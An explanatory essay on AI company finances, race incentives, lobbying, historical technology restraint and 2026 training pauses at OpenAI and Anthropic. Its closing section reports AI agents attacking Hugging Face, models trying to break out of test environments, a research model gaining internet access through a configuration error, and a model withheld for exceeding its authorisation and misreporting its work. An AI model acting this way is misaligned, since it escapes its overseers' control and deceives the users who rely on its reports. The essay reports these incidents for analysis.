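This is a recent change. According to Financial Express (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Its operating loss also grew, from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, so investors were paying for most of its work. The 2026 quarterly revenue figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and the first-quarter figure is calculated from the half-year total.

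| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) | Share of operating costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 | 11% |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 | 36% |
| January to March 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 | 74% |
| April to June 2026 | 11.56 | 0.97 | 109% |
| July to September 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | 97% |

The improvement came mainly from compute costs falling as a share of revenue. Hindustan Times reports that compute cost Anthropic 251 per cent of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The company's quarterly compute bill grew about sixfold over that period, but its revenue grew thirtyfold, largely because of Claude Code. Anthropic also says that better models made its technology cheaper to develop and run.

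Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter for two main reasons, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It had bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, and it recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation programme. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is poor evidence that sales no longer covered the research. The expensive compute is a more serious problem, since Anthropic warns that it may need more of it.

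Some of the revenue is also of doubtful quality. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. On nine months' revenue, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than the company's operating loss for the period. These customers probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers, so Anthropic's rivals may be helping to pay for its research while they use its products to catch up.

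### Why the $80.7 billion loss used little cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times its operating loss. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) explain in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars this way.

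Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion, through a note that converts into 1 per cent of the shares. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, those shares are worth $3 billion, and the company must record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid nobody. Such changes in the value of notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss. By the end of September, the net loss for the year had reached $104 billion, including $94.3 billion from revaluation. A further $10.4 billion came mainly from the way Anthropic had to record financing agreements with its partners.

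The noteholders' gain from revaluation comes at the other owners' expense, but it doesn't reduce the research budget.

Anthropic's cash gives a better idea of how much investors' money it has used. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint, and it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments:

money consumed = $141.1 billion − ($112.4 billion + $19.3 billion) = $9.4 billion

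That is less than 7 per cent of what it had raised. Three months later it still held $131.9 billion, despite the operating loss. The $9.4 billion is a net figure, since Anthropic spent far more than that and customers paid for much of it. The combined operating losses for 2024, 2025 and early 2026 were higher, at $11.7 billion, partly because some costs, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash. Anthropic also earned more than $1 billion in interest in half a year.

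Most of what investors have given Anthropic has therefore not yet paid for any research. Anthropic holds this money as a reserve, which helps it sign contracts for compute it will need to pay for later.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish its accounts, so its figures come from the press. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) summarises reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to about $10 billion in the third. According to an early December Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times (2026), OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic. OpenAI has not published its operating loss for the third quarter, so we can't calculate what share of its costs customers cover.

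Companies that grow this fast prefer to quote a run rate, which can be much higher than their booked revenue. Anthropic booked about $35 billion in the year to September 2026. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives a run rate of about $68 billion. Both numbers are correct, but the run rate is based on the assumption that customers will keep buying at the latest pace.

OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. The total was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal target. But on 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion.

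Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in November that the company had finished the third quarter with a run rate of close to $50 billion. The $70 billion figure also describes the end of September, so a fall in sales can't explain the difference. Friar's figure fits the quarterly revenue better, because a run rate of $70 billion would mean sales of $5.8 billion a month, about 75 per cent above the quarter's average.

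OpenAI does not appear to have explained the higher figure. Somebody may have projected a whole year's revenue from the burst of use that followed the launch of GPT-6 in September. One week with $1.35 billion in revenue would give an annual run rate of $70 billion. The sources may instead have counted signed contracts that had not yet produced revenue, or they may have been wrong. Until somebody explains the gap, $50 billion is the safer figure to use.

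### What the compute commitments count

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $417 billion to $901 billion. The lowest, from Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, covers payments Anthropic has promised since late 2025 whatever happens to its business. The higher totals add cancellable contracts, chip leases, conditional deals, and later agreements.

| Anthropic's total | What it counts | Source |
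|---|---|---|
| At least $417 billion | Firm promises since late 2025 to rent chips and servers | Yeni Şafak |
| Over $475 billion | Agreements for compute capacity over seven to ten years, including some that Anthropic can cancel | Mint |
| Over $750 billion | The same agreements and deals to lease chips | Mint |
| Up to $807 billion | All the contracts listed in the October prospectus | Muppidi and Hirsch |
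| $895 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the November amendment, almost all for compute | CNN Chile |
| $901 billion | Long-term purchase commitments and leases, in a count published after the amendment | Mint |

Deals worth another $150 billion to $175 billion have no fixed price. Adding these to the highest total gives more than $1 trillion, which may be how some analysts reach estimates of about that size.

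The largest contract that Anthropic can leave is with SpaceX. It is worth $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month, but from early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has much less freedom to leave its contracts with Amazon and Google, each of which expects around $110 billion from it. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic must pay both companies "regardless of actual usage".

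Reports usually give a figure of about $750 billion for OpenAI, but they disagree about what it means. Hindustan Times describes it as computing commitments OpenAI has signed up for by the end of the decade. Mint calls it projected spending through 2030. A company can revise a projection if sales fall short, but it would have to renegotiate or break a contract.

The totals also cover different periods. Anthropic's contracts run as late as 2045, and only about $448 billion of the $895 billion falls due by the end of 2030. If OpenAI's $750 billion consists of firm contracts, OpenAI must pay about 1.7 times as much as Anthropic over roughly the same years, and its sales are smaller.

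### Why fixed contracts need future sales

Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027. The remaining $378 billion due by the end of 2030 comes to about $116 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, compute took 55 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. To keep it at that share, the company would need:

$116 billion ÷ 0.55 ≈ $211 billion of revenue a year

This is about three times its pace in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) likewise concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

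Suppose instead that Anthropic's sales stopped growing and stayed at $68 billion a year. If its costs other than compute stayed at their third-quarter level, about $31 billion a year, it would have $37 billion a year left for compute. Its compute costs would exceed that by about $33 billion in the first year and $79 billion in each year after. The $132 billion it held in September would run out around the end of 2028, and each further $80 billion from investors would last about another year. Cancelling the SpaceX contract would reduce the shortfall, but Anthropic would then have less compute to sell or use for research.

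Growth doesn't have to be spectacular to avoid this. According to the Irish Times, Henry Blodget, a former dotcom analyst, calculated that Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88 per cent in February to 4 per cent in September. Growth of 4 per cent a month compounds to 60 per cent a year. If Anthropic kept that up, its revenue would average about $250 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030, which would be enough. But it would have to grow at that rate for more than four years, and fast growth usually gets harder as companies get bigger.

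The contracts may also give Anthropic a motive to build more capable models. It must pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, so it has a strong reason to use them, and it needs products that customers will spend several times as much on as they do today.

### How much the revenue depends on new models

According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. This helps explain why the company wants its releases to overlap.

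The figure probably overstates what Anthropic would lose if it stopped releasing models. When a better version of Claude appears, existing customers switch to it, and their spending then counts as revenue from a new model. Many would have kept using the old version if there had been nothing newer. If every developer stopped releasing models at the same time, much of that revenue would probably continue.

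If only one company stopped, its customers could move to a rival's newer model. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stayed flat after GPT-6.2 got a mixed reception. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that customers disliked and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. There are other plausible causes. Anthropic mentions seasonal effects, and Hindustan Times reports that customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been pushing staff towards tools built in-house. Five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so a few such decisions could reduce its sales substantially.

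Competition also lowers the price of what older models can do. Yeni Şafak cites data from Morningstar, an investment research firm, showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 per cent between the end of 2024 and October 2026. According to Epoch AI, open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer that released nothing for a year would therefore probably have to compete with much cheaper models of similar ability.

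Customers still pay a premium for the best models. In August, open models handled more than half the text that passed through Vercel, a platform for software developers, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. The premium gives Anthropic a large income only while its models are better than the cheap alternatives.

For this reason, the $5.2 billion profit that Anthropic might have made without research compute would not have lasted. The company needs some of its spending on new models to keep its existing customers, so it is harder to treat sales revenue as money that a laboratory could freely spend on something else, such as safety.

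### What investors paid for in November

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. Hindustan Times put the sale at $81 billion, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) at $93.5 billion, and Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) at $119.5 billion. The figures may differ because some include extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, or shares sold by existing owners. Anthropic warned on the cover of its prospectus that it would receive nothing from the owners' sales.

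Even $81 billion is more than twice everything Anthropic earned from customers between the start of 2023 and September 2026. The company already had more than $130 billion, so it didn't need the money to continue its current research. It told investors it would spend the proceeds on compute, hiring and other general purposes.

According to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026), Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell to $73.85 on 25 November and recovered to $106.45 by the end of the month. The company's business can't have changed that much in eleven days, so investors were changing their minds about its future, or about AI companies in general.

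The report that OpenAI had missed its target came out on the evening of 3 December. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) describes it as the trigger for an overnight fall in technology shares. The next day, shares in the chip companies Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each fell about 8 per cent. Cloud and chip companies count on OpenAI as a major customer, so doubts about its sales quickly led to doubts about their own.

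Anthropic's shares rose 4.1 per cent that day to a record $126. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* attributes the rise to Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in revenue. That is plausible, but investors had also just been given another reason to buy, the news that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100, a leading share index, from 21 December. The bank JPMorgan expected index funds to need more than $12 billion of the shares. The one-day rise is therefore weak evidence that investors now trust Anthropic's business more than OpenAI's.

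At $126 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.66 trillion, 47 times its revenue over the previous year, which is more than investors would pay for its present sales alone.

Customers and investors are also harder to separate than the accounts suggest. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute and resell its models. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

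If investors had stopped funding AI in September 2026, Anthropic could probably have continued its research at about the same scale, because customers were paying for nearly all of it. It could not have honoured its compute contracts through 2030 without much higher sales. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it wouldn't have had to stop at once either, but its larger losses would have used up the money faster. Google DeepMind would have been the least exposed, since Alphabet's other businesses pay for it. A loss of investor confidence would therefore slow the planned expansion of AI research much sooner than it would end existing research.

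## Why is it hard to stop work that pays at every step?

AI companies need new models to keep their customers, and so far better models have brought in more money. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think this could lead to a disaster that none of the companies wants. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, they compare the companies to people "climbing a ladder in the dark". Every rung but the top brings "five times as much money", from $10 billion to $50 billion, then $250 billion and $1.25 trillion. But if anyone reaches the top rung, "the ladder explodes and kills everyone", and nobody knows where the top is.

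A company that cared only about its expected earnings would keep climbing even when the risk was high. Suppose it has $50 billion, the next rung would raise that to $250 billion, and an explosion would leave it with nothing. Climbing has the higher expected value unless the chance of an explosion is above 80 per cent. But even if the chance were 10 per cent at each rung, a company that always climbed would probably set off an explosion by the seventh rung.

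A run of safe rungs is not very reassuring either. If the top is equally likely to be any of the next ten rungs, the first step has a 10 per cent chance of reaching it. After five safe steps, only five possible rungs remain, so the sixth step has a 20 per cent chance.

Greed can't fully explain why AI developers keep climbing the ladder toward more capable AI, because they would die too if a rung proved deadly. They must also believe that the next rung is probably safe. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody can be sure the next rung is deadly, but they reply that "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die".

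The ladder analogy assumes that a fatal rung exists and that nobody can inspect a rung before stepping on it. The reviewer in Transformer agrees that the climb must stop at some point until somebody works out how to make advanced AI safe, but thinks the book fails to explain why an AI with strange goals would necessarily exterminate people. Laboratories would reply that they inspect the next rung by testing models before release, though a model that recognises a test may pass it without being safe.

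Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the same temptation in January 2026. He wrote that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this his bleakest passage. He complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even simple measures, such as controls on chip exports, because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. He also called the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable". This was a convenient belief for the head of an AI company, and it is hard to reconcile with his call in September for the whole industry to slow down.

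### What the company risks and what everyone risks

A company can have good reason to take a step that is bad for society, even if its managers estimate the danger honestly. Suppose the next model would bring a company $20 billion and society as a whole $200 billion. But it also has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost society $1,000 trillion. The company is worth $1 trillion, so its owners can't lose more than that on their shares.

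company's expected loss = 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

society's expected loss = 0.1% × $1,000 trillion = $1 trillion

The company expects to end up $19 billion better off, so it goes on. Society expects to end up $800 billion worse off, so it would stop. The answer depends on the size of the risk:

| Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected result ($ billion) | Society's expected result ($ billion) |
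|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +19.9 | +100 |
| 0.1% | +19 | −800 |
| 1% | +10 | −9,800 |
| 3% | −10 | −29,800 |

Society should stop if the risk of releasing a model is above 0.02 per cent, but the company has no selfish reason to stop until it reaches 2 per cent. Nobody can measure whether the risk is 0.01 or 0.1 per cent. Society's decision depends on which it is, but the company would go on either way, so it has little financial reason to find out.

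If the catastrophe is human extinction, $1,000 trillion is a low estimate of the loss, since it values each person alive at roughly $120,000. A higher estimate would lower the risk that society should accept, but the company's limit would stay at 2 per cent. Economists have used fuller models to study how much risk society should accept.

The sums leave out that the company's owners and staff would die too, but including this may not change their minds. An employee might want $20,000 to accept a 0.1 per cent risk of death. If the new model would add $1 million to the value of her shares, she would still favour releasing it.

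Making companies pay for the harm they cause would not solve the problem, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay damages of $1,000 trillion. After a bad enough catastrophe, no court would be left to order payment. A government that wanted to change the company's decision would have to act before the catastrophe.

### When a rival will take the step anyway

A rival can change the decision even for a company that cares about everyone. Suppose the company counts the whole $1,000 trillion as its own loss, but is 99 per cent sure that a rival will take the same step and create the same danger. Holding back would remove only 1 per cent of the risk, worth $10 billion, and would give up $20 billion, so the company goes ahead.

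This argument works only if a second developer adds no danger. If each company's model has its own 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a company that holds back removes about half the total risk, a reduction worth roughly $1 trillion, even if its rival is certain to continue. A laboratory that defends its work by pointing to its rivals should also explain why its own models don't add to the danger.

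Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, doubts that the companies or countries are necessarily in a race. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) describes a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. If building is harmless, both players should always build. If building is certain to destroy everything, so that each player loses 10 units, neither should ever build. At a 50 per cent chance of destruction, each player does best by copying the other.

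Her payoffs give the following rules for other levels of danger:

| Chance that building destroys everything | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace made up the payoffs for illustration and points out that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If we raise the loss from destruction from 10 units to 1,000, the 45 per cent threshold falls to about 0.9 per cent. The 90 per cent threshold doesn't change, because once the rival builds, holding back no longer prevents the disaster. Between 0.9 and 90 per cent, both players will hold back if they trust each other and build if they don't. A halt would then depend mainly on each side being able to check what the other is doing, and neither would sacrifice anything by keeping to it.

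*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety the teams give up if they do race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

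Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ *µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the cost:

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

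The other formulas in the paper cover teams that know their own capability or everyone's. If *µ* is 1, so that dropping all safety helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
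| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger grows with enmity between the teams and, in most cases, with the number of teams. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This weakens the case for laboratories publishing more about their progress, but Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

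Profitable products probably make the race more dangerous by adding teams. Investors who see what AI already earns are more willing to fund another laboratory. But we can't use the model to judge whether a halt would work, because it assumes that teams can't decline to build and that no government can stop them.

### Who gains a stake as sales grow

If Anthropic had stopped work in 2024, when its sales were still small, few people outside the company would have lost much. Many more people now depend on its growth.

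Anthropic's staff own some of its shares. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says that the founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company will match. These promises may make the staff less selfish, but they also give charities a reason to hope the share price keeps rising.

Suppliers have gained even more. Nvidia's market value rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Amazon and Google are counting on their long compute contracts with Anthropic. Data-centre lenders get their money back only if tenants' sales grow enough to pay the rent.

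Customers have a weaker interest in further progress. A company that has reorganised its work around Claude would suffer if Claude disappeared, but much less if it stopped improving, especially if its competitors' models did too. Customers might therefore tolerate a halt to training that suppliers and shareholders would fight.

Governments gain tax revenue and economic growth from AI, and some also want it for their armed forces. Amodei writes that data centres already account for a substantial part of American growth, which ties the US government's political interests to the financial interests of large technology companies. He thinks this helps explain why the government opposes regulation and why the companies are reluctant to criticise the government.

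### What the industry has spent on politics

Some of these groups pay to influence the rules. Nvidia spent $640,000 on lobbying the US government in 2024 and $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, puts their combined spending for that quarter higher, at about $7.5 million, up 61 per cent from a year earlier. The totals differ because Nvidia uses a different accounting method.

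PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Anthropic's lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 therefore cost less than 0.02 per cent of its revenue. Some lobbying could make restraint easier. Infobae reports that OpenAI discussed antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which companies might need before they could agree to slow down together.

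The industry has spent much more on elections, mainly through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Its donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that a group affiliated with Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for such rules, and that Meta set up two super PACs, one of which pledged "tens of millions".

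Anthropic has funded the other side. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, which wants more government oversight of AI, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic does not allow the group to spend the company's donations on elections. These donations show that the head of one campaign group was wrong to tell Infobae that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation. But neither network's stated aim is a halt.

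The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state politician who had co-written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

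AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the election cycle, with little visible return. Sledge calculated shortly before the November 2026 vote that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

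The campaign spending may still influence AI laws, since much of it went to candidates in safe seats who will now vote on them. But governments seem more likely to hesitate to restrain AI because they want the economic growth and fear falling behind other countries than because of campaign money.

### Valuable technologies that people have held back

Grace argues that people don't develop every profitable technology as fast as they could, which suggests that profit doesn't make a technology unstoppable. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She also thinks economic pressure is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

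AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) draws lessons from three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But most of that value would be avoided damage spread over the whole world, which no company could charge for as Anthropic charges for Claude.

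To compare such cases with AI, we need to know how much profit people gave up, whether they had a substitute, and who could enforce the limit.

Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in ways its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Dozens of countries forbid the practice, and Grace notes that they reached similar policies without an explicit agreement. But the profit they have given up so far is probably small, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Governments can also enforce the ban fairly easily, because doctors need licences and anyone with a sample can test the resulting child's genes.

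Genetically modified crops were a bigger business when Europe restricted them. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. European farmers and seed companies have probably lost hundreds of millions of euros a year. But farmers could easily use ordinary seed instead, and Europe kept importing modified soya to feed its animals. Officials control which seeds farmers can buy and can test plants in the field. The limit held in Europe but didn't stop farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina from planting modified crops on a huge scale.

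Nuclear power involved much larger sums. Many countries built few new reactors after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. Reactors are easy to find and need licences and special fuel, so a government that wants to stop them can. How much profit was at stake is unclear, because many projects ran far over budget, partly because of safety rules. Countries often used coal and gas instead, which also kill people through air pollution, so holding back on reactors led to deaths as well as financial losses. France continued to get most of its electricity from reactors, and China is still building them.

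Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are the best example of governments stopping an established industry almost everywhere. Companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but scientists found that the chemicals damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and later to end nearly all of it. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of the revenue of DuPont, the largest producer, and DuPont could sell the replacements. A few companies made most of the supply, the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries to comply. When somebody in eastern China began making a banned CFC again in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the air and production fell.

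| Case | Profit given up | Substitute | Who could enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germline editing | Probably small so far | Testing embryos | Medical regulators and courts |
| Modified crops in Europe | Moderate | Ordinary seed, imported feed | European and national regulators |
| Nuclear power | Possibly large, but uncertain | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | National licensing bodies |
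| CFCs | Small for the main producer | Other chemicals | Governments acting under a treaty |

### What carries over to AI

These cases show that people can hold back a profitable technology. We can't use them to estimate how often such attempts succeed, because Grace and AI Impacts were looking for examples of restraint. The clearest successes involved less money than AI does, or came before a large industry had formed. CFCs, for example, were a small part of DuPont's business, while general models are nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

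A halt covering all the companies might still cost them less than a reader would expect from these numbers. They would probably keep much of their revenue, since customers would have no newer model to switch to. They would also save the billions of dollars they now spend on training. The biggest losers would be shareholders who had paid for rapid growth and companies, such as Anthropic, that had promised to buy more compute than their existing customers need.

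Governments could enforce some parts of a halt more easily than others. Like CFCs, advanced chips come from a few suppliers, and a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a reactor. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He says China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and argues that export controls could therefore slow it down. If he is right, the same controls could slow authoritarian countries during a democratic halt, which weakens his claim that they would simply keep going.

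Small-scale work would be harder to police. AI methods improve, so developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of ability, and a finished model is a file that people can copy. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international authority to monitor any cluster with more computing power than eight of the best chips of 2024, according to Transformer. They also want to outlaw publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. A limit that low on computing power would cover many universities and ordinary businesses as well as the leading laboratories. Inspectors would need access to the buildings or reliable monitoring of the chips, because they would have nothing like the air samples that exposed the CFC producers.

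## What happened when AI companies slowed down in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training and held back a new model. Both kept selling the models they had already released, so the year was only a partial test of whether companies that depend on sales can stop, but it is the best evidence so far.

### OpenAI's halt in August

OpenAI slowed down for two reasons. In July its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Early tests then suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows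 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had made such a commitment over cyber risks before.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that follows pre-training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller runs and tests continued, as did work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

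OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold. It doesn't say when it first held the large run back, so the length of that delay is unclear. It began releasing Astra six days after the restart (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Only a small group of testers got access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

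OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That equals one to three hours of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The estimate doesn't include the cost of the halt.

The lasting cost may be the monitoring that OpenAI introduced. It estimates that checking a model's reasoning and actions adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the model during training and tests. If the number of chips is fixed, then:

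share of compute left for the work itself = 1 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 83%

The monitoring would reduce the monitored work by about 17 per cent while it lasted, whereas a two-week halt removes about 4 per cent of a year's work. Over a year, the safeguards could easily slow research more than the halt did, although OpenAI stresses that the overhead varies a lot from task to task.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, although OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. The improvement came from several long-running projects, so we can't credit it to two weeks without training.

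### The September halt and the shelved model

The new safeguards soon proved incomplete. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended both training and internal use of its most capable models.

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI cut its research systems off from the internet, used teams of agents to look for remaining weaknesses and fixed what they found.

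The company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had separately found several weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so outsiders had not confirmed that it was safe to resume.

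In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model didn't meet safety standards. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The two accounts may describe the same behaviour, since a model that misreports its work is deceiving its user.

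*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, so customers got an update 17 to 47 days later than planned. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the original Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

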